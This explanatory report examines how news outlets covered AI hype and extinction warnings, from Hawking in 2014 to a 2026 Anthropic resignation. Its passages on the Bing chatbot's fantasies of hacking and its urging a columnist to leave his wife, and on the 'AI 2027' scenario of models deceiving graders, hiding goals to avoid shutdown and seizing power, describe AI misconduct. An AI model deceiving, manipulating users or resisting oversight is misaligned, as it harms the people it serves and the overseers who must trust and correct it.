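# How mainstream news and comedy programmes have covered AI hype and warnings of AI catastrophe

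## What does it mean to say that the media amplify AI hype and AI doom?

By early 2023, a few weeks after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, television stations were airing stories about chatbots nearly every day, according to CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University's review of the first six months of coverage. Much of the reporting on artificial intelligence (AI) dealt with business, schools and jobs. Some of it included predictions that machines as able as people would soon exist, and warnings that such machines might kill everyone.

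Critics of the press say that it amplifies both "AI hype" and "AI doom", meaning that it gives these claims more reach or credence than the evidence warrants. A journalist can report an executive's forecast without amplifying it, for example by printing it beside the executive's earlier forecasts and asking someone with no stake in the company to judge it. Printing the forecast alone lends it the newspaper's authority. Other critics have nearly the opposite complaint, that reporters dismiss the whole subject.

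### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but definitions differ in important ways. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and measures AI systems with the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. The term had been in the news for years when, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on a new model by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", which Franzen (2026) used as a title.

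Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. It was in the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives to build it. Reporters and executives often blur the distinction between superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser distinguishes the range of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) were broad but barely articulate. Musser adds that, by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago.

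Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A typical 2023 headline reported that the "Godfather of AI", the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, thought AI could kill humans and that there might be no way to stop it. The usual argument is that AI systems will improve their own design faster and faster, producing a superintelligence whose goals differ from human ones in a way that proves lethal. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical article, traces this argument to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014.

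The last step does not require anyone to build a malicious machine. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour explains the argument that training may leave a system with a goal its designers did not intend, and that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and hide the goal until it can act freely. He rejects this argument because he thinks a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does, and that people who worry about such goals have mistaken a regularity in its output for a cause. *Humanity in the Age of AI* looked for the phenomena the argument requires and found none in the record from 2023 to 2025, which ends before the models of 2026.

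Hype consists of claims about a technology's powers or prospects that go beyond the evidence available at the time. For example, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition or a threshold. Researchers also have no generally accepted test for AGI. Hype in this sense can turn out to be right. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes it as over-promising about the future that sometimes leads to a breakthrough and often does not.

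Some scholars think AI hype is harmful even if its forecasts come true. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype weakens democratic control and helps the industry concentrate power and resources.

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, which encourages readers to understand it in a particular way. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo framed AI as a dispute over extinction by publishing an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who believes the threat is real, and a sceptical reply. However, Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, saw a greater threat in the harm AI companies do to the environment. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* objects to the most common frame, in which AI will either save everyone or kill everyone, with little debate about the many outcomes in between.

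Agenda setting is the effect of news attention on which subjects the public and politicians think are important. A possible example came in September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated to the European Parliament a warning about extinction from AI that had made headlines in May. The timing is consistent with agenda setting but doesn't prove that the headlines influenced her.

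### Who speaks

Four groups recur in the coverage and in the dispute about it. Laboratory executives, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, run companies that build the most capable systems, and they both sell their products and warn about them. Researchers who warn about AI include Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the risks (Fortune, 2026). Yudkowsky wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares.

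Critics of present-day harms study damage they attribute to AI already in use, such as biased decisions, fraud, lost work, copying without consent and energy use. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender of the University of Washington are two of the best known. Sceptics about capability, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, doubt that current methods will lead to AGI.

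The groups overlap. Marcus lists Bender among the sceptics whom newspapers neglect, and Amodei is an executive who also warns of AI's dangers. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch ask for attention to responsibility now, but say they also take long-term risks seriously.

### How a warning can work as promotion

Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts the seller's claims about what the technology can do and objects to the consequences, which leaves the audience more convinced that the technology is powerful. The concept helps to explain why a company would advertise its product by saying that the product might end the world.

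The word applies to much more than talk of doom. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) discusses software that supposedly reads people's emotions from their faces. US officials have mostly debated whether it is biased. Debating only bias risks conceding that the software works, even though research has repeatedly undermined the theory of emotion behind it.

Warnings of extinction can help sell AI because they imply that it is highly capable. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a machine able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle your office email. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists other benefits that critics have seen for AI companies: investors conclude that AI will be extremely powerful, regulators turn to the few people who claim to understand the danger, and questions about copyright and surveillance get less attention.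 Media companies also gain from the subject.

Quanta Magazine (2026) traces how one case passed from a company to the public. OpenAI published an unsettling story about its GPT-4 model in the document released with the model, but left out the prompts and interventions people had used to help bring about the events. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others then retold such stories to audiences who had no way of knowing what was missing.

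When a company admits that its product is dangerous, people usually find the admission more credible because it goes against the company's interests. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met in 1953 and decided to call for more research into a danger that scientists had already found. If warnings of extinction attract money and influence, they lose that extra credibility, though they may still be true. Whether AI could kill everyone depends on how AI systems behave and what people do with them, and a speaker's shareholdings are not evidence about either.

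Several writers who criticise AI warnings as hype accept that the risks may be real or the warnings sincere. Serazio holds that the risks can be real even while OpenAI and Anthropic look forward to trillion-dollar stock market listings. Seymour, writing in Jacobin, does not doubt that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger believe what they say. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), a campaign essay, tells readers not to believe the criti-hype, but also describes rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure as a serious threat.

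*Views on AI aren't binary* reports the argument that even well-meaning academics may promote corporate interests whenever they discuss existential risk. That may be true, but a charge that applies equally to paid and unpaid speakers, sincere or not, cannot help readers tell a sound warning from an unsound one. Some opponents of the industry hold a similar view for their own reasons. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* finds it "dangerously inadequate" to answer AI by calling it hype, or by calling doom talk advertising.

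### Four complaints that usually travel together

Criticism of the coverage tends to combine four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. For example, a newspaper might publish very little about extinction and still quote only executives.

One claim is that extinction takes up too much of the coverage. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, says that the American press spent weeks that September telling the public that software had become aware and was about to kill everybody on the planet. Testing the claim would take a content analysis, in which researchers code a defined sample of news items by fixed rules and count the results. The result would depend heavily on the sample, because a subject can fill front pages for a fortnight and still be a small share of the year's AI news. Even a perfect count would not settle how much is too much, because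 a reader who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and a reader who puts it at zero will disagree about whether the same share is excessive.

Critics also complain that journalists quote too narrow a range of people. Torres (2026) says in *The Media Is Failing Us* that major outlets keep giving a platform to Bostrom, Soares, Coxon and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and that all four belong to one intellectual movement whose beliefs few reporters understand. Marcus accuses the New York Times of presenting one side and lists seventeen people, besides himself, whose views it rarely mentions or explores.

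To count sources, researchers record every person or organisation that a sample of articles quotes or cites, and sort them into categories. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a British study that compared the number of sources from industry with the number from universities. Such a count would test the complaint that corporations dominate coverage, but it would miss much of what bothers Torres and Marcus. They object to shared beliefs, and a professor may hold the same beliefs as an executive. To test their complaints, researchers would have to code what each source thinks as well as who pays them.

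Another claim is that journalists overstate what AI can do and how soon it will do more. Nieman Lab's *“AI” discourse as misinformation* says that reporters who just write "AI" confuse AGI with the generative AI that people can use today. Jones complains that reporters "parrot the round numbers" when a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10 or 20 percent, and seldom ask for evidence.

Specialists' views at the time show whether a claim went beyond the evidence then available. For example, Marcus cites a survey by AAAI, a leading society of AI researchers, in which more than 84 percent of respondents said that neural networks alone would not be enough to reach AGI. The later performance of AI systems shows whether the claim was correct. A forecast can go beyond the evidence and still prove correct, but only a forecast with a date and a threshold can be checked against later events.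 Stated probabilities of extinction mostly can't be checked this way, because people alive in 2036 won't know whether 10 percent was a bad estimate or whether it was a good one and humanity was lucky.

The remaining claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present-day harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages the public to ignore data centres and the use of AI in war. Counting extinction stories cannot establish this, because total coverage of AI has grown and both subjects may have grown with it. Researchers would need to check whether reporting on bias, fraud or energy falls when extinction stories surge. To test the effect on readers, they would need to give some people an article about extinction and others a different article, then ask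 everyone how much present-day harms concern them.

### The opposite complaint

Some journalists think the media's real failure is neglecting AGI. In *The media reckons with AGI*, Hashim wrote at the end of 2024 that most reporters dismissed the subject as science fiction or a marketing stunt, while people inside the companies were sincerely trying to build AGI and expected to succeed soon. He compared this with coverage of climate change. After the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the United States Senate in 1988, news organisations spent decades balancing the science against its deniers, and the public and policymakers took the problem less seriously than they should have. Hashim allowed that the forecasts of AGI might be wrong, but argued that a fair chance of their being right made AGI a major story.

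*The Case for Journalism on AI* adds Hashim's figure of about 20 journalists worldwide who cover AI full-time and roughly 100 who cover it part-time. Both works come from Tarbell, an organisation that funds AI reporting and so has an interest in calling for more of it. As with the laboratories' warnings, that interest does not settle whether the call is right.

Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose of the New York Times similarly told readers in early 2025 that AGI was near and that most people underestimated it. In CJR's *Max Read on What ‘AGI Is Coming’ Actually Means* (2025), the technology critic Max Read replied that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were plainly not sceptics. He said that AGI had no agreed and measurable meaning, and that journalists who announced its coming were helping companies to raise money.

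Researchers could check part of what Read and Hashim disagree about by coding whether articles that mention AGI dismiss the idea, accept it or examine it. Whether reporters missed a real story also depends on what AI systems later did, and on whether the press reported it when it happened. Hashim does agree with the critics of narrow sourcing. He objected that nearly everyone who took imminent AGI seriously worked at an AI company, and he wanted newsrooms to bring in academics who study its effects on inequality.

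## How did the BBC and the New York Times present AI risk figures from 2014 to 2025?

An AI risk figure is someone whom news audiences know mainly for warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Stephen Hawking was instead famous as a physicist with motor neurone disease when he told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which included a basic form of AI.

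In *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Rory Cellan-Jones (2014) accurately introduced Hawking as one of Britain's pre-eminent scientists, though his field was not computer science. The BBC article summarised in two sentences his argument that a machine that matched people would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete and would be superseded. This explains how AI might overtake people, but not why it would then wipe them out.

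The report also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time" and that it would help to solve many of the world's problems. But he expected full AI within a few decades, and said nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or conceivably destroy them. He disagreed with Hawking almost entirely about how likely catastrophe was, rather than whether it was possible. The next day, AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared Hawking's scenario with the "Terminator" films.

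### A columnist and a chatbot

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours typing to the chatbot that Microsoft had built into Bing with OpenAI's technology. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) wrote that the program had produced fantasies about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. No AI risk figure appears in the column. Roose gave the warning himself, writing that he now worried less about factual errors than about AI learning to talk people into destructive acts, and perhaps one day carrying out dangerous acts of its own.

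Roose added caveats. He wrote that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot towards its limits, that it was not sentient and that it could not do any of the things it described. It was guessing at suitable next words, he said, and might have been imitating science fiction or responding to his own dark questions. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that the length of the chat may have contributed to the chatbot's responses. Roose quoted no independent researcher, but he made many of the points a sceptical one would have made.

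The Times also published the transcript, under a headline quoting the chatbot, "I Want to Be Alive". In the chat, Roose described the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the dark part of the personality that people hide, and asked what Bing's was like. The chatbot first answered that it might not have one. Roose asked it to try anyway and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It warned that its next answer was "not the real me" and "just an experiment", then listed what its shadow self would want if it had one, including to be alive. Roose kept the "if" in his column, but the transcript's headline left it out. He also wrote that the chatbot's declaration of love came "out of nowhere", though earlier in the chat he had told it that he felt good about it and liked its being honest and vulnerable with him.

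Still, readers could check this because the Times printed his side of the conversation. OpenAI did not do the same with its unsettling story about GPT-4.

### The "godfather" leaves Google

On 1 May 2023 the Times ran a news report headlined "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". The reporter, Cade Metz, had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton at Hinton's home in Toronto. Metz described Hinton's path "from A.I. groundbreaker to doomsayer" and reported that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work.

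Metz set out Hinton's fears roughly from the nearest to the most distant: the internet would fill with fake pictures and text, AI would upend the job market, and later versions of AI might threaten humanity. Metz explained the last fear in two sentences, saying that AI systems often learn unexpected behaviour from the data they analyse, and that this becomes dangerous once people let the systems run code they have written themselves. Hinton had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind in 2022, when he saw what much larger systems could do.

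Metz wrote one sentence on the dissent, saying that many other experts, including many of Hinton's own students and colleagues, considered the threat hypothetical. He named none of them and gave none of their reasons, though the article was long and included Hinton's views on Pentagon funding in the 1980s.

Hinton himself objected that Metz had implied he left Google in order to criticise it. In a post reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, he wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had "acted very responsibly", a remark reported in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). The correction matters because readers tend to assume that a man who resigns to denounce his employer is a whistleblower, and Hinton was saying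 that he wasn't one.

The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* followed within a day, and RNZ ran the same story under the same title in New Zealand on 2 May 2023. The BBC got a fuller account of the mechanism by asking Hinton what he had meant in the Times by "bad actors". He described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin lets robots set their own sub-goals, and the robots settle on getting more power. He also said digital systems might surpass people because many copies of one model can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had found out.

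Nobody in the BBC's article disputed the danger. Matt Clifford, chairman of a British government research agency, called for heavy and urgent investment in AI safety. Only Hinton tempered the warnings. He thought that in the shorter term AI would do far more good than harm and that development should not stop.

The BBC then went further than Hinton had. It described AGI as something that "can be trained to do a number of things within a remit" and gave ChatGPT as an example, which would mean AGI was already on sale. It ended, in its own voice, with "Make no mistake, we are on a speeding train right now" and the worry that the train would one day lay its own tracks. Other outlets used even more alarming language. JOE's *The Godfather of AI warns we're in grave danger* (2023) described Hinton as joining critics who thought technology companies were "putting the planet in peril".

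All these outlets used the "godfather" label, usually with a hedge such as "often called" in the Times or "widely seen as" at the BBC. The label has a factual basis, since Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for the work on neural networks that led to today's chatbots. Journalists call all three godfathers, but in a headline about one man the word suggests a single founder who can speak for the whole field, including its future. Hinton told the BBC that he was an expert on the science and not on policy. LeCun thinks the other two are badly wrong about extinction.

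### Extinction in one sentence

LeCun gave his view four weeks later. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton and Bengio.

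Many outlets covered the warning that day. Channel 4 News' *Artificial intelligence could cause 'human extinction', AI leaders warn* (2023) opened with "As apocalyptic warnings go, today is right up there." On American public radio, MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) began with the prospect that AI might soon be more powerful than people and might take control of them or destroy the world.

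The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* covered the warning more carefully than the BBC had covered Hinton. Its fourth sentence is "But others say the fears are overblown". Further down, LeCun said that most AI researchers respond to such prophecies by "face palming". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that current AI was nowhere near capable enough to cause these disasters and that talk of them had distracted attention from near-term harms. Elizabeth Renieris, an Oxford researcher, was more worried about biased automated decisions, misinformation and the transfer of wealth to a few companies. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, replied that people should not set present concerns against future ones, because work on today's problems can help with later ones.

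The article is weaker at explaining how AI might cause a catastrophe. It lists four possible disasters from the Center's website. People might turn AI into a weapon, for example by using drug-discovery tools to make chemical weapons. Misinformation might destabilise society. A few regimes might use AI for surveillance and censorship, or humans might become dependent on machines, as in the film *Wall-E*. As the BBC summarised them, none of these disasters extends to human extinction. The article reports that some eminent people feared the end of humanity and others did not, but it explains little of either side's reasoning.

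The BBC also said that coverage of the "supposed 'existential' threat" had snowballed since March, when Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a halt to work on more advanced systems. By then Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, was answering reporters' questions about the threat. He said people would be concerned by the reports and he wanted them to "be reassured" that the government was looking carefully at it.

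TIME magazine was blunter than the BBC, whose headline used the word "could" and attributed the claim to experts. The cover of TIME's issue dated 12 June 2023 carried the words "The End of Humanity" in large type, with the letters A and I standing out in the last word. The only sign of doubt was a question about how real the risk was.

### Two columnists and a deadline

In March 2025 two of the Times's best-known writers told readers, as their own view, that AGI was close. Ezra Klein's podcast episode of 4 March had the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". His guest was Ben Buchanan, formerly the Biden administration's top AI adviser. Buchanan could speak with authority about what officials expected, but the word "knows" also implied that they were right.

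In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus accepted the guest's definition of AGI but put the chance of its arriving within two or three years at almost zero. He thought Klein had done the other side a disservice and that words like Klein's encouraged people to make bad bets. *The AGI Mythology*, a critique by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, cites Klein's episode when it describes the US government as the "chief enabler" of the companies racing to build AGI.

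Roose's column of 14 March, "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready", also ran in the Oman Observer as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. It begins with a series of paragraphs that each start "I believe". In one, he predicts that at least one company will claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026. In another paragraph, Roose argues that hardened sceptics are "wrong on the merits" and give people a false sense of security.

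Roose argued that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed by it, which had not been true at the social media companies he covered in 2010. He cited a competition mathematics test on which one OpenAI model scored 9 percent and its successor, a few months later, scored 74 percent. Programmers told him that AI now did most of their actual coding. He also raised the objection that executives profit from inflated claims, and answered that three independent people, Hinton, Bengio and Buchanan, agreed with them. Both writers relied on Buchanan within ten days of each other.

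Roose acknowledged that "some experts doubt that AGI is imminent" but did not name any. He said his dates might be wrong because problems with energy, chips or the methods themselves could delay progress. Even if AGI came in 2036, he wrote, people should start preparing now, mostly by taking steps that were sensible anyway, such as strengthening cybersecurity.

### "AI 2027" in both outlets

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit in Berkeley, published "AI 2027", a detailed fictional scenario about an AI company called OpenBrain. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Both the BBC and the New York Times covered the scenario.

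Roose covered the forecast first, in a column that also appeared as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He watched Kokotajlo write the predicted steps on a whiteboard: AI becomes a superhuman programmer in early 2027, then a superhuman AI researcher, then a superintelligent one that builds better versions of itself, and soon after that it surpasses people at everything. Roose told readers about Kokotajlo's successful predictions from 2021 and his ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long issued dire warnings about AI. He reported Kokotajlo's stated estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone more loosely, as a 70 percent chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

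This time the column included a named critic, Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, who had reviewed the scenario and thought it had no basis in scientific evidence. Roose also wrote that current AI tools could barely order a burrito without getting stuck, and he wasn't convinced that AI with superhuman programming ability would automatically pick up the other skills required. He warned that dramatic stories tend to leave out boring outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well.

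Ross Douthat, a Times opinion columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo at much greater length for a podcast published on 15 May, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), and greeted him with the phrase "herald of the apocalypse". The interview also carried the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", but within minutes Kokotajlo told Douthat that his best guess was now 2028.

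The interview has one of the fullest accounts among these items of how the catastrophe is supposed to happen. Kokotajlo explained that companies train AI by grading its results and cannot look inside it to see whether it is honest, so they can only penalise the lies they catch. The AI may therefore learn to succeed at research and to appear good without learning to follow the rules. In the scenario, engineers find signs of deception, and their company chooses a quick fix that only hides the problem. Competition with China then pushes both governments to hand more and more of the economy and the military to AI. The systems wait until they have enough power to stop pretending, then kill everyone.

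There was no second guest to reply to Kokotajlo, so Douthat supplied the scepticism himself, calling it "pressure testing" in his own "limited, limited way". He pointed out that a robot factory needs land and supply chains, which people control, and bet that mass production of robot plumbers would take five to ten years after a superintelligence had designed one. Kokotajlo thought this reasonable but too slow. Douthat also asked how much intelligence can achieve, arguing that an AI slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola would not thereby control a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed that one had to judge such powers case by case. Douthat's were good questions from a well-read layman, though an AI researcher might have pressed harder on whether Kokotajlo's account of how AIs are trained was right.

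The Times published the missing argument one day later, in a news report by Metz. In a note on its website, *Radically unpredictable times* (2025), the UCSF NeuroAI Lab called the two articles "radically contrastive". Metz stated his conclusion in his headline, which Slashdot repeated in *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*. Many scientists told him that AGI would need at least one idea nobody had yet had. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere and a former student of Hinton's, argued that current systems predict the next word or pixel, which is very different from what people do. Metz also cited AAAI's survey of AI researchers, most of whom doubted that existing methods would produce AGI. Although he was writing a news report, Metz took a side as plainly as Roose did in his columns.

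The BBC covered "AI 2027" in August with a short film, an article and a 24-minute edition of its technology programme, which TheTVDB's *AI and the Future of Humanity* (2025) dates to 2 August. The film, the BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025), is titled "Is this how AI might destroy humanity?" and illustrates the scenario with eight minutes of narration and AI-generated video. The narrator opens with an unqualified prediction, "This is what the world will look like", then attributes it to a group of researchers and carefully attributes most of what follows. A critic first speaks more than halfway through, after viewers have seen invisible biological weapons wipe out most of humanity.

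The critic calls the story "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon", and likes it only as a motivation to wake up. The BBC World Service reports the critics' main objection, that the scenario never explains how the AI becomes so much more capable, with driverless cars as an example of slow progress. One of the scenario's authors describes its less deadly ending, in which the company unplugs its most advanced system and returns to a safer one. The narrator closes by suggesting that Altman's promise of a gentle utopia sounds just as much like science fiction.

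The BBC's written version for West African readers, *Na so AI fit take destroy human beings for 2027?*, names the critic as Gary Marcus and adds that he considers effects on jobs a more serious problem. Unlike the Times pieces, it also includes comments from Yundan Gong of King's College London, who studies Chinese technology. The scenario's plot depends on a Chinese race for superintelligence, but Gong said that people in China mostly discussed it on informal forums and blogs, as something close to science fiction.

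In India, *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* (Kanchwala, 2025) left out the balance in the BBC's film and promoted it as chilling footage of "exactly how it will happen". Kokotajlo kept moving his predicted dates, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported another postponement in January 2026.

### The prophet and his reviewers

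On 12 September 2025, the New York Times profiled Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for twenty years, as "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom". Currier (2025) reproduces the headline and the opening, in which Yudkowsky tells the reporter, Kevin Roose, that there is a 99.5 percent chance of AI killing him. The Indian newspaper DT Next ran the text under a shorter headline, *DoomsdAI*.

Roose called Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher". He described the Rationalists, whom Yudkowsky inspired, as a loosely organised movement or a religion, "depending on whom you ask". Roose reported that Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade, wrote a vast Harry Potter fan fiction and swapped a golden top hat for a newsboy cap before his book tour. He also reported that Altman credits Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, and that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's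 founders to their first major investor. Yudkowsky had at first resisted a profile, arguing that rational people should care about ideas and not personalities.

Roose's profile covers Yudkowsky's ideas briefly. It outlines the usual argument that an AI could rapidly improve itself and pursue goals its makers did not intend, using the example of an imaginary machine that destroys humanity to make paper clips. It adds Yudkowsky's point that intelligence and kindness are separate traits, so a smarter AI will not automatically be friendlier. Roose also put several objections to Yudkowsky, including progress in the study of what happens inside AI models. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. The comparison assumes that his theory is as well tested as gravity, and no critic in the profile points this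 out.

Roose himself put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, a figure he called "vibes-based", and did not think the problem of controlling AI was hopeless. But he thought Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, deserved some credit for being frank.

Other Times contributors were more critical. Stephen Marche, reviewing the book for the paper, compared reading it to spending time with "the most annoying students" from college, according to Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. In August, David Wallace-Wells (2025) had suggested in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* that AI might change the world but probably wouldn't remake it. He began with the alarm of 2023, when a survey found that between a third and a half of top AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something as bad.

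Coverage returned to warnings in October, when Yudkowsky made his case on The Ezra Klein Show. The same month Stephen Witt, who has written a book about Nvidia, published a guest essay called "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World". He contrasted Bengio's fear that an AI might design a lethal pathogen with LeCun's view that such talk is ridiculous, and his own view was closer to Bengio's.

### Balance inside the article, or between articles

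The BBC usually included opposing views in the same report. Its reports on Hawking, the extinction statement and "AI 2027" each quote at least one critic, as one would expect given that its charter requires impartial news. Its coverage of Hinton's departure does not. The Times mostly spread opposing views across separate articles. Roose and Klein disagreed with Metz and Wallace-Wells, and the profile of Yudkowsky contrasted with the review of his book. A daily reader of the Times in 2025 would have found both sides of the argument about AGI, explained better than the BBC usually had room for.

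Few people read all of a newspaper's coverage of a subject, though. Roose's columns appeared individually in Oman, Malaysia and India, and someone in Muscat who read his claim that hardened sceptics were wrong may never have seen Metz interview one. The BBC's method has a different weakness, because "Others say the fears are overblown" tells readers that experts disagree without helping them judge who has the better case. Roose at least showed readers where he stood by giving his own estimate of 5 to 10 percent and admitting that it was little more than a feeling.

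The BBC and the New York Times both introduced the people who warned about AI with religious or family labels, namely "godfather", "prophet", "preacher" and "herald of the apocalypse". "Godfather" gave Hinton authority before he had made an argument. "Prophet of doom" made Yudkowsky prominent but also made him sound like a crank. Critics who think the Times promoted him and admirers who think it mocked him can therefore cite the same headline.

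## What happened in the news when an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026?

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

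The technology blogger paddo (2026) discussed the rest of the thread in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon wrote that executives express fear in private but word their comments to the press to sound sensible. He said Anthropic understands the stakes but races anyway because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly. He thought the remedy might have to include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

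Coxon's charge was narrower than most summaries of it suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate against the pressure of competition, not fake, and had said that private companies should not make such a decision alone. Coxon told TIME magazine, in an interview that The Bhutanese also ran as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he left because he had concluded that things were speeding up and were not under control, not because of any single breakthrough.

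### The replies from inside the companies

Evan Hubinger replied on X within hours. He leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

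Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. paddo reports that he told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In an interview with CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he also said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks and that "we need to slow down".

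Viewers who heard only the line about agreeing with Jacob would have missed most of what Amodei and Coxon disagreed about. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. Coxon had also said that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide, but Amodei proposed that Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

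### 169 million views

Coxon's first post had more than 90 million views in under 24 hours, by TIME's count. It had over 115 million on the evening of 9 September, when Axios published an interview with him, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). By the following afternoon it had over 150 million, according to *But he fails to answer the most essential question* (Forlini, 2026), and paddo recorded 169 million on the morning of 13 September. Almost nine-tenths of those views therefore came within two days, before most of the long television and radio items went out. The press spread the story to people who don't use X, but it didn't cause the surge on X.

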